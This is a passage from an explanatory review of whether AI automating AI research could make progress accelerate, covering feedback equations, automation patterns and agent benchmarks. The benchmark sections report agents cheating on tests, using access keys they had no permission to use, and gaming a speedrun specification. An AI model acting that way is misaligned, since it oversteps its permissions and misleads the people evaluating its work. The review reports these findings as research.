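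Other omissions could make the estimates of r too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for agents. The equation also treats a brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If talent matters more than numbers, making AI researchers smarter could speed up progress by more than the equation implies.

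Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a separate estimate by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ideas also get harder to find in the 17-month calculation (β = 1.01), but growth in labour more than offsets this.

### Very large numbers of researchers

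A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. This is surprisingly high, since larger teams usually have more trouble dividing up their work. The 17-month calculation also relies on λ staying this high as labour grows in step with software quality. By the time the pace is ten times faster, the lab has about 360 times its original research labour.

No historical data cover such an expansion. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked these growth models against growth of a few percent a year. If some steps in research must wait for others, as Trammell argues, λ should fall as the workforce grows. Once λ fell below β, progress would stop accelerating, even if r had started well above 1.

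In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that larger groups of AI agents already bring poor returns. He reviews experiments in which groups of agents work on hard problems, and finds that the clearest evidence on larger groups points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10 to 100. Such returns would be far too low to keep progress accelerating if each doubling of software quality took a fixed percentage more research than the last.

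Naam also discusses an 88-hour run in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked at the same time and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He points out that we can't tell from the team's size how much the additional agents contributed. A run with 1,000 agents on the same problem would have been a useful comparison. He accepts that output can rise in proportion to the number of agents when their jobs are independent, so the gain from adding agents depends largely on how much of AI research a lab can split into separate jobs.

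### When people still do some of the work

During partial automation, research labour no longer grows in proportion to software quality. If a 1% improvement in software raises effective research labour by s%, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λs−β), and progress accelerates only if r × s is above 1. With r at 1.39, s must be above 0.72.

AI can raise research labour by getting faster or cheaper at tasks it already does, or by taking over new ones. Tadepalli calls the first efficiency and the second capability. If the tasks left to humans are a bottleneck, Amdahl's law eventually limits how much efficiency gains can add, and s falls towards zero.

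s can stay high if AI keeps taking over new tasks. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly, so that the pace depends only on what people still do. If the human share falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5% as software quality doubles twice, research goes from 10 to 20 to 40 times its original speed. Labour then doubles each time software quality does, as it would under full automation. But if each doubling removes only a quarter of the remaining human work, s is about 0.42, and progress fades unless r is above 2.4. If r is 1.39, each doubling has to remove about 39% of the remaining human work to keep progress from fading.

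An AI with uneven abilities could therefore make progress accelerate before it can do everything, if the gaps in its abilities close quickly enough. If those gaps stopped closing, a lab with a 40-fold speed-up would still progress much faster than before, but its progress would no longer be accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general version of this condition that applies at any level of automation. They ask when AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that it keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

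- the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, where effort combines human labour, AI labour and experiment compute
- the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more capable AI
- the percentage rise in capability from 1% more efficient algorithms

Acceleration is self-sustaining as long as the product stays above 1. The product could fall again later, if easy improvements run out or another bottleneck appears.

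### How strong the loop is now

To quantify this condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes the long-run return to research 1. On their figures, a gain of about 15% in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by one point. The loop sustains itself only if that extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

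One point separates Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. Anthropic staff later reported that a newer model made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

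Reasonable changes to the inputs can reverse this result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one of the listed estimates, the threshold would fall to about 7%. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

Another correction has a large effect in the opposite direction. The fourfold figure is what staff believed about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Even if it is right, people are only one input to research. If labour is a third of research costs, roughly its share in one estimate of model training costs, making everyone four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6. That is 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs. In a note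 on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

Naam was more pessimistic, arguing in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calculation above gives a gap of about that size if AI raised total research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points. That increase seems plausible, so his number is a reasonable estimate of how weak the loop has been on average. It is less useful for predicting how strong the loop will be after another year of automation.

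To support this, he points out that OpenAI's models finished research tasks without human help 80% of the time only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. A leading model reached the same success rate on METR's coding benchmark for tasks of about three hours. This is good evidence that full automation was further away than benchmarks suggested. But it doesn't measure the strength of the loop, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still make the person helping it much more productive.

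Naam also notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, each doubling of token use raised experiments per researcher by about 7%. That is a small gain, but token use started from a low base. OpenAI (2026) reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year and was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August. A shortage of chips could also have limited the number of experiments, and counting experiments doesn't show whether they got better.

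His remaining argument is that AI progress takes ever more training compute and thinking time. This is true, but the feedback equation already accounts for it. These growing requirements make acceleration harder, but they prevent it only if AI's contribution can't grow as fast as they do.

### Feedback through hardware and money

If the supply of chips is fixed, software improvements alone have to sustain the acceleration. But AI can also help design chips, and AI companies can spend their revenue on buying more. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes how AI that improves itself could also speed up other technologies and the production of goods. Their technical paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), models how progress in one field of research feeds into others.

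Two feedback loops that are each too weak to keep accelerating alone can do so together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes software improve 0.8% faster, and the same is true of hardware. Each would slow down if the other did not improve. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in either makes the other improve 0.3% faster. When both get 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, so both can keep accelerating. For any number of linked fields, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects is above 1. This eigenvalue, 1.1 in the example, measures how strongly the whole network amplifies its own growth.

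As Chan and colleagues summarise the result, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. Because the result depends on the speed of automation, it does not imply that a lab can automate most tasks and then leave the rest to people indefinitely. Chan and colleagues also point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

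An AI with uneven abilities can speed up AI research more easily by earning money, because customers will pay for AI that is useful to them even if it is bad at choosing research questions. The company can then buy more chips and hire more people to do the work the AI does badly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this already obvious for individual companies, although outside investors still fund most of AI companies' spending.

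Both routes are slower than software. A lab can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Local opposition can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after such opposition.

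## Theory: how the shape of capability growth sets the timing

AI speeds up AI research well before full automation if it takes over time-consuming parts of the work early and people can carry on with the rest. The speed-up comes late if AI saves little time until its weakest skill has caught up. Two AI systems could be equally far from full automation and still help by very different amounts before they reach it.

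### Four routes to full automation

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the route matters. Suppose ten years of progress at the old pace separate today's AI from full automation. Tasks that AI can do take no time, and all other tasks take as long as before. Let x be the progress so far, in years at the old pace, and let a(x) be the share of the work that AI can do at that point. The next small step of progress, dx, then takes (1 − a(x)) dx of calendar time, so the total time is

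T = ∫₀¹⁰ (1 − a(x)) dx

The table applies this formula to four patterns of growth. Its last column shows when overall AI progress reaches twice the old pace, which happens once AI can do half the work.

| Pattern | Share of the work AI can do | Calculation | Calendar years to full automation | Pace doubles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late jump | Nothing until the last step | ∫₀¹⁰ 1 dx | 10 | 10 years |
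| Late rise | Nothing for five years of progress, then a steady rise to 100% | 5 + ∫₅¹⁰ (1 − (x − 5)/5) dx = 5 + 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.9 years |
| Steady rise | A steady rise from 0% to 100% | ∫₀¹⁰ (1 − x/10) dx = 10 − 5 | 5 | 3.75 years |
| Early rise | A steady rise to 80% by year four of progress, then a plateau until the last step | ∫₀⁴ (1 − x/5) dx + ∫₄¹⁰ 0.2 dx = 2.4 + 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 years |

The early rise is the quickest route even though AI cannot do a fifth of the work for six of the ten years of progress. AI can therefore speed up research a lot early on despite a persistent gap in its abilities, as long as people can fill that gap.

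With a steady rise, the pace of progress increases slowly until late in the five years. It reaches 1.3 times the original pace after two years and 1.6 times after three. It doubles only after 3.75 years, and passes 10 times the original about 18 days before the end. The lab makes 3.7 years' worth of progress in the first three calendar years and 6.3 years' worth in the last two, so a straight-line forecast from the first three years would greatly underestimate the next two.

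This happens because early automation saves the most calendar time, while late automation adds the most speed. If AI takes over a tenth of the work after one year of progress, it saves 0.9 years by the end. If it takes over that tenth after nine years, it saves only 0.1 years. But automating the first tenth of the work raises the pace by just 11%, while going from 80% to 90% automation doubles it.

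Compute limits would make these speedups smaller. Suppose half the time at the old pace went on waiting for experiments and training runs, and AI shortens only the other half. The late jump still takes 10 years, but the late rise now takes 8.75, the steady rise 7.5 and the early rise 6.8. The order is the same and the differences are half as large. No pattern can more than double the pace, and the steady rise gets close to doubling it only at the end.

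Chip supply is a separate problem, because a lab that makes ten years of progress in five calendar years has had only five years to buy chips. If half of the old progress came from adding chips, and AI speeds up only the other half, the steady rise takes 6.1 years instead of 5.

### Order, speed and persistence

The four patterns differ in what order abilities arrive, how fast they arrive, and how long the last weak one stays weak. These can vary separately.

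The order in which AI gains abilities matters because some cover much more of the working time than others. Suppose AI gains four abilities, one each after 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 years of progress, and they cover 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the work. Full automation takes five calendar years if they arrive in that order, and seven and a half if they arrive in the reverse order. An ability can be hard for AI to learn, and prestigious among scientists, without taking up much of a lab's time. If writing and debugging code takes up more of that time than choosing research questions, full automation comes sooner when AI learns to code first.

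The faster AI's share of the work grows, the shorter the whole timetable becomes. If that share rose steadily to 100% over five years of progress instead of ten, full automation would take two and a half calendar years instead of five. The pace of progress would still double three-quarters of the way through that calendar time.

The effect of a persistent weakness depends on what it takes to fix it. In the early-rise pattern, the final fifth of the work can't be automated until the lab has made what would have been six years of progress at the old pace. This takes only 1.2 calendar years because the lab is working five times as fast. Even a weakness that lasted 20 years of progress would be gone after four calendar years. Until then, the pace would stay at five times the old one, since nothing new was being automated.

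But some weaknesses may not shrink just because the rest of the lab speeds up. AI has got better at mathematics and coding by making attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. Chan and colleagues contrast these fields with others, such as biology, where feedback is slower, noisier or more expensive. Research judgement probably lies somewhere in between. A small experiment may give a result in an hour, but it may take a year to find out whether a line of research was worth a year's compute. If AI has to learn research judgement from outcomes that slow, it could stay weak at it for years, however quickly everyone writes code. In that case, if AI stays very uneven, as Toner expects, there would be a long plateau.

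People also have to be able to take over the tasks that AI does badly. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey gives a toy model in which output is the product of the productivity at each task. Suppose people score 1 on each of three tasks, while AI scores 4, 4 and 0.05. AI alone produces 0.8 and people alone produce 1, so a lab that had to choose between them would keep its people and see no speed-up. A lab that could give each task to whichever is better would produce 16.

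If AI's weakest score doubles to 0.1, AI alone produces 1.6, and the lab that couldn't divide the work switches to AI all at once. From outside, this would look like a sudden jump in ability, though only one score changed, and only to a tenth of the human level. When work is hard to divide between people and AI, gradual improvement can therefore lead to a late jump. The 16-fold gain is less reliable, because multiplying the scores lets very high ability at one task make up for ordinary performance at another.

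### How sudden the change is

Forecasters call the period in which AI goes from moderately useful to better than people "takeoff". The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that a slow takeoff starts earlier than a fast one if both end at the same point. AI in a slow takeoff is more capable at every moment before then, because it improves steadily rather than through a late breakthrough.

Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could do all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimated a probability of about 10% that takeoff would last less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten years, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrived by 2100. He warned that these estimates were not robust. Open Philanthropy's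 full report estimated that going from the first level to the second would take about 10,000 times more effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). In a simulation with rising investment and AI help in research, the median time to do so was three years.

For AI research in the illustration, the same measure is zero for the late jump, 1.6 years for the late rise, 2.7 for the early rise and 3.2 for the steady rise. So the late jump has the fastest takeoff but the latest arrival. However, the illustration assumes that full automation needs the same ten years of progress in every case. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough may also think it could come after four years of progress. The late jump would then take four calendar years, less than the steady rise.

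Davidson's later *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (Forethought, 2025) separates five questions about "takeoff": how long the change from human-driven to AI-driven progress takes, how much faster progress is at the end of it, whether progress then keeps accelerating, how fast it eventually gets, and where it levels off. The answers can combine in many ways. The change could take months or decades, and it could make progress 2 or 100 times faster.

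Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that the change will be extremely sudden. One is that every feedback loop has a delay, which is shortest for software and longest for building chip factories. The other is that AI will take over tasks one by one, particularly where the tasks are varied, slow to finish or poorly covered by existing data. For both reasons, software research should change more suddenly than chip design, and chip design more suddenly than chip production.

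Software research could also speed up most at first, because a lab can add AI researchers without waiting for new factories. Forethought cites estimates of 2 to 20 times the earlier pace of software progress, but calls them very speculative. It also draws on interviews in which experts guessed that an AI chip designer thinking 100 times as fast as people would speed up hardware progress only 2 to 4 times.

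Progress after full automation depends on r, the returns to research effort. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress. They put the chance at about 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and about 90% if AI and robots build the chips too. They expect any acceleration to end in a plateau. Their estimates leave out regulation and other human decisions to slow down.

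So a lab could have a large speed-up before full automation and little acceleration after it, or the reverse. With an early rise and an r of 0.7, progress would become five times faster while people still did a fifth of the work, jump again at full automation, and then gradually slow down. With a late jump and an r of 1.4, progress would seem unchanged for ten years, then speed up and keep accelerating.

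### The time between rounds of improvement

In the illustration, all progress helps researchers immediately. In practice, much of it reaches them only when the next model is ready. Suppose the steady-rise lab gets a new model once a year, and each one includes all the progress made by then. Full automation then arrives after six years instead of five, and until then the pace never exceeds 3.2 times the old one. With a new model every three months, full automation arrives after five and a half years. The delay matters most near the end, when the lab in the original calculation makes a year's progress in 18 days. That would be impossible if training a model took three months.

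Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, calls this delay the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It is how long one round of the feedback loop takes, from a better AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Progress can speed up because each round brings a bigger gain than the last or takes less time. Only shorter rounds can produce the infinite growth that some of the standard equations predict.

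If rounds never take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of them fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so total growth by that date is finite. Growth can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit before it. This happens, for instance, if rounds take a year, six months, three months and so on, which adds up to two years. The gains also have to add up without limit, but they can stay the same size or even shrink slowly.

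The result shows what would end a period of acceleration. Suppose each round makes AI 20% better, the first round takes six months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. If a round can never take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after about 50 months. Progress is then six times as fast as in the first round, and it continues at that rate.

Ord thinks a floor of this kind is particularly likely. Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the instructions and tools around a fixed model, but each improves only a small part of the system and soon stops producing gains. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He describes a plausible path in which progress starts at a human pace, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, continues at a fast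 but constant rate, and finally levels off.

On this path, much of the acceleration comes while AI is taking over from people, and it fades once the rounds are about as short as they can be. An unevenly capable AI can contribute because it can shorten a round by quickly preparing data, checking code and starting experiments, even if it can't run the whole round. The constant rate that follows could still be alarming. Ord notes that a lasting tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

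His argument also weakens forecasts from models without a generation time. In a simple simulation from the paper on linked feedback loops by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. The simulation can still describe the early acceleration well, but the last part depends on rounds becoming shorter than they realistically can.

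Ord's theorem is compatible with a large acceleration. If the floor is a day rather than a month, progress could speed up enormously before reaching it. Ord told the interviewer Wiblin (2026) that AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but the mathematics alone cannot support that judgement about the world.

Like Cunningham and colleagues, Ord thinks progress could stay narrow. Even with unlimited computing efficiency, AI might still be bad at tasks that no automatic test can score.

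### Gradual in AI research, sudden elsewhere

Daniel Paleka's essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) gives a reason to expect something like the steady rise. The leading companies all want to automate AI research more than any other job, because success there helps with everything else. They work on every part of it constantly, so they have probably already taken any easy gains. They give other professions less attention until AI research is mostly automated, and then turn to them with much better tools. A teacher or a novelist would see a more abrupt change than an AI researcher would.

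Paleka adds that poor results from AI working alone are weak evidence about how much a lab is speeding up. A company can train its models to do the tasks that take up researchers' time, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, spotting odd results and raising an alarm when a run goes wrong. These tasks have clear measures of success, and the company can record its own staff doing them and train models on the recordings. It doesn't first have to work out how to teach a model to come up with good research ideas, because researchers supply the ideas and get their results back sooner.

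This is a good argument against the late jump but a weaker one for a steady rise, because constant effort doesn't guarantee constant results. Companies might work on research judgement for years without success and then solve it in a few months. Even if AI's share of the work rose steadily, research speed would not, because the same increase in share adds far more speed when AI already does most of the work. Researchers who found each new model modestly better than the last could still be surprised by how quickly the final few arrived.

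Companies may be able to automate much office work quickly once they try, because it is done on computers and leaves records. Fields that need new data or slow physical trials would change more gradually. AI companies also need revenue, so they have a reason to automate their customers' work before they finish automating their own.

### Whether weaker researchers add up

The main argument for late acceleration is that many mediocre researchers cannot replace one excellent researcher. If so, AI could multiply a lab's workforce a thousandfold and achieve little until its quality crossed some threshold, after which research would speed up sharply. Chan and colleagues accept that the premise may be true, and Tadepalli's objection that the feedback equation undervalues talent also rests on it.

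Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, explains why quality might matter so much. A weaker programmer may plan twice as many steps as necessary and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many more layers of planning, and the disadvantage grows with each one. If each layer doubles the time, a project with five layers would take 32 times as long.

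Mistakes compound in the same way. Suppose a research project depends on ten decisions in a row, and one wrong choice ruins it. An agent that gets each decision right half the time succeeds in about one project in a thousand, while one that is right 90% of the time succeeds in about one in three. A moderate improvement in judgement turns a nearly useless researcher into a productive one, which is the sort of threshold the argument implies.

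But the threshold is sharp only when mistakes are hard to discover. The calculation assumes that nobody notices a wrong decision until the project has failed. If a person checks the three decisions that matter most and always gets them right, the weaker agent's chance of success rises from one in a thousand to one in 128. If an easy test reveals each mistake at once, the agent can try again and needs about two attempts per decision.

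The same applies to large numbers of weak researchers. Suppose an excellent scientist's ideas work one time in five and a mediocre agent's work one time in 500. A hundred agents can match the scientist if testing an idea takes a minute on one chip. But if each test takes hundreds of chips for a week, the lab would run out of compute long before the agents found an idea that worked.

A related objection is that companies could already hire more junior engineers if ordinary research labour were so valuable. This objection has some merit, and it is consistent with a shortage of chips. But new staff take months to recruit and train, and each is one more person to coordinate with. AI agents are also available at any hour and can finish some tasks many times faster than junior engineers, so a researcher can get the result while still thinking about the question.

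Salaries are weak evidence of how much researchers differ in ability. Meta has offered a few AI researchers enormous sums, which might suggest that they are far better than their colleagues. Epoch AI discusses another explanation, the superstar effect, in which a small difference in quality leads to a large difference in pay. A company can afford to pay a great deal for a slightly better decision if it improves a billion-dollar training run. Researchers who are paid a hundred times more are therefore not necessarily a hundred times better, and nobody has a good way to measure ability directly.

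Research as a whole may not have a sharp threshold even if individual tasks do. Second Thoughts predicts that AI will master tasks one after another, with the complex and novel ones last, and that the whole process will take years. If AI research consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI goes from useless to perfect at one of them after each year of progress, full automation takes 5.5 calendar years in the illustration, compared with 5 for a perfectly smooth rise. A late jump occurs only if all the thresholds lie close together or one scarce skill holds back nearly all the work.

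Research judgement could be such a skill if AI had to supply it. As long as people supply it, AI that lacks it can still save them time, so the threshold argument applies mainly to how much AI can do on its own. The late jump therefore seems the least likely of the four patterns. A plateau caused by poor judgement seems much more plausible, and its height would depend on how much of the work a few good human researchers can direct.

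### Telling the patterns apart

The pace of AI progress is a poor early indicator. After two calendar years in the illustration, the pace would be 2.2 times the original with an early rise, 1.3 times with a steady rise, and unchanged in both late patterns. A 30% increase would be hard to distinguish from the effect of better chips or a lucky discovery. AI's share of the work would differ more clearly, at about 55% with an early rise, 23% with a steady rise, and zero in the late patterns.

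The share here has to be a share of the time that research used to take. Counting lines of code would be misleading, because AI might write most of the code while the schedule still depended on meetings and experiments. A better record would show how many days of each project went to thinking, coding, checking and waiting for compute. If the human part keeps shrinking with each new model, automation is still rising. If it stays at a fifth through several models while benchmark scores improve, the lab has probably reached a plateau.

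Even an accurate figure for the share needs to be compared with how fast progress would have been without AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that maintaining the current pace may require more automation as improvements get harder to find. If progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, AI that doubled it would only restore the old pace, and a graph of capabilities would not show the speed-up.

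To estimate what comes next, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. Ord wants them to report their generation times, meaning the time from one model to an improved successor. If that time fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, the feedback loop would be speeding up. If it stayed at three months while agents did more of the work, training or testing would probably be limiting the pace. He cautions that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is or isn't under way, since later rounds may differ from earlier ones.

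A lab could test the threshold argument more directly by adapting the experiment Trammell proposed. Besides teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 weaker agents, it would give the same problems to one strong agent, with equal compute for experiments. The problems would need to include some where checking an idea takes little compute and some where it takes a lot. If the largest teams of weaker agents caught up only on the problems that take little compute, better judgement would matter most where experiments need the most compute. If they fell far behind on both kinds, plentiful but mediocre AI would be worth much less than one would expect from the number of agents, and a late acceleration would be more likely.

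## Experiments: which parts of AI research AI agents do well and badly

In a controlled test, researchers give an AI agent a task, a fixed budget and a scoring rule, then compare its result with people's results. These tests are the most direct evidence of where the gaps in AI's abilities are. On problems that a computer can score within minutes, the best agents now match or beat experienced researchers. They do worse when the goal is vague, and there is little good evidence on how well they choose research questions.

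METR's RE-Bench (2024), an early test of this kind, used research engineering tasks designed by experts. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such tests take hours rather than days, run on one or a few chips and rely on automatic scoring.

### Training a model for one target

The first and longest phase of training produces a base model, which can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training alone. Each agent got a small base model, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI research. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code. The test covered all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks.

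The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average score of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% before any post-training, and their developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain over the base models may have come from merely teaching them to answer in the right format, because their average rose to 18.1% when Rank and colleagues just put a few worked examples in their prompts.

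The results also varied widely between benchmarks. Opus 4.6 raised the average score for calling software functions correctly from 1.5% to 75.9%, but raised the score for competition mathematics only from 1.7% to 5.0%. On a few individual benchmarks, the agents' models outscored the developers' versions. One agent got Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's post-trained version scored 67%. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent could let the model's other abilities get worse.

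One run shows how agents waste time and how they recover. With less than ten hours left, Claude Opus 4.5 started training a model on about 203,000 coding examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours. The job timed out after almost six. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, fixed a loading error and used its remaining time for two passes over 30,000 examples. The model went from solving none of the test problems to solving 37%, for less than $5 in AI usage fees. An experienced engineer would probably have estimated the running time first, but would have cost far more.

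Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or generating data with access keys they had found but had no permission to use. Rank and colleagues had another AI model check runs for forbidden data or substituted models, and gave any flagged runs the base model's score.

The March scores are now old, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) runs the same test with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that have raised scores by giving the agent's work more structure. One of them, AutoTrainess, provides set procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. These procedures draw on human training expertise, so the improvement isn't all due to the agent. The software around a model can also make a large difference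 to its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% with OpenAI's own coding tool and 7.7% with an open-source one.

### Building a general assistant

Huang and colleagues set a broader task in September and October 2026. Ten agents, each using a different AI model, started from the same Nvidia base model and had six days to turn it into the best assistant they could. Each had 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) and $300 for calls to AI models. Nobody told them which benchmarks would count toward their scores.

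All ten agents produced a working assistant. Huang and colleagues scored each agent by how much of the gap it closed between the base model and Nvidia's post-trained version. If the base model scored 20 on a benchmark and Nvidia's version scored 60, an agent whose model scored 50 would have closed 75% of the gap. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76% across 12 benchmarks. The other nine closed between 32% and 57%.

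People also compared the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. Nvidia's version came first in the raw votes, but tied with GPT-6 Astra's after Huang and colleagues adjusted for people's preference for long and heavily formatted answers. However, Huang and colleagues had turned off step-by-step reasoning in Nvidia's version, and no human team worked with the agents' budget. The result shows that an agent can get close to a professional product, but not whether it would beat a few engineers given the same chips and six days.

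The agents mostly used known methods. All of them trained models on public collections of instructions and answers, and six then used standard methods for training on people's preferences. Their engineering was sometimes impressive. After seven hours and 39 test jobs, GLM-5.3 gave up on a standard training program and wrote its own, which ran about seven times faster. But because reserving computer memory was free, the agents reserved so much that chips sat idle while other agents' jobs waited, and the organisers had to impose a limit.

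Agents were not very good at deciding how much research to do. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, with 981 of its 1,000 GPU-hours unused, because its model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had written. People still preferred its model to two that had taken about 1,000 GPU-hours each, and computing time had no clear relationship to quality across the ten agents. GPT-6 Astra kept training for days after choosing its final model at hour 43, but never found a better one.

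In a second stage, each agent got three more days and a record of how people had voted on its model's answers. Eight of the ten models moved closer to Nvidia's in the adjusted ratings, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. One model became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Three models from the first stage already gave more harmful help than the base model, and the original instructions had not mentioned safety. An agent can therefore respond well to feedback and still worsen something it wasn't asked to protect, such as safety.

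### Making training faster

Some research gains help a lab directly, because faster training lets the same chips do more runs.

OpenAI tests how well a model can do AI research before releasing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, discusses OpenAI's November 2026 safety report on Astra and the cheaper Sol. In one test, a model has to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy. The post describes the latest improvement as a "huge jump" and a sign of how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful at a task. In other tests, models look for the cause of failed OpenAI experiments, write faster kernels and do a shorter version of PostTrainBench. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement but Sol had not.

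Speed tests need careful checking because a model can save time by exploiting the rules. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes how Claude Fable sped up the training of a small image-recognition model. A later audit found that some of the changes were legitimate improvements and others gamed the task's specification. A lab that relied on the total speedup would have overestimated how much faster its own training could get.

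Improving the training algorithm itself seems to be harder. In *AI4AI-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026), agents get four hours on a GPU to improve the training algorithm of one of ten existing research projects. They sometimes succeeded, but not reliably, and how much thinking they were allowed to do made a big difference.

### Choosing the next experiment

In all of these tests, good code can make up for mediocre experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates coding from the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The model under test only decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave this coding agent to 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each of the eight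 tasks, with 40 hours of computing on one H100, and the best attempt set the standard for that task.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20 to reach the same score, its multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert, including salary. So on problems like these, AI now seems better than good human researchers at designing experiments, and much cheaper. But the expert was the best of only two or three recruits, and a leading company's best scientists might do better.

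How fast the models are improving depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores, ignoring how long the models took to reach them, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert's solution scores 1. These scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration.

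Both can be true because progress on a task usually slows as the work goes on. Suppose the expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 10 hours and 1 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.25, because the expert reached that score in 10. A later model that reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.05 has a multiplier of 2. The multiplier has risen eightfold, but the final score has risen by only a sixth.

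The compute multiplier is more relevant to a lab that is short of chips, because it shows how much sooner the lab would get the same result. The final score better indicates whether AI can get further than people do. The three-month figure is also based on less than a year of models, and its 95% interval is 1.7 to 5.0 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn assumed the faster trend would continue and put it into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of how automated research could lead to superintelligence. The model's probability that better research judgement alone could sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in the largest projects as in experiments on one chip.

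### Luck, novelty and missing scores

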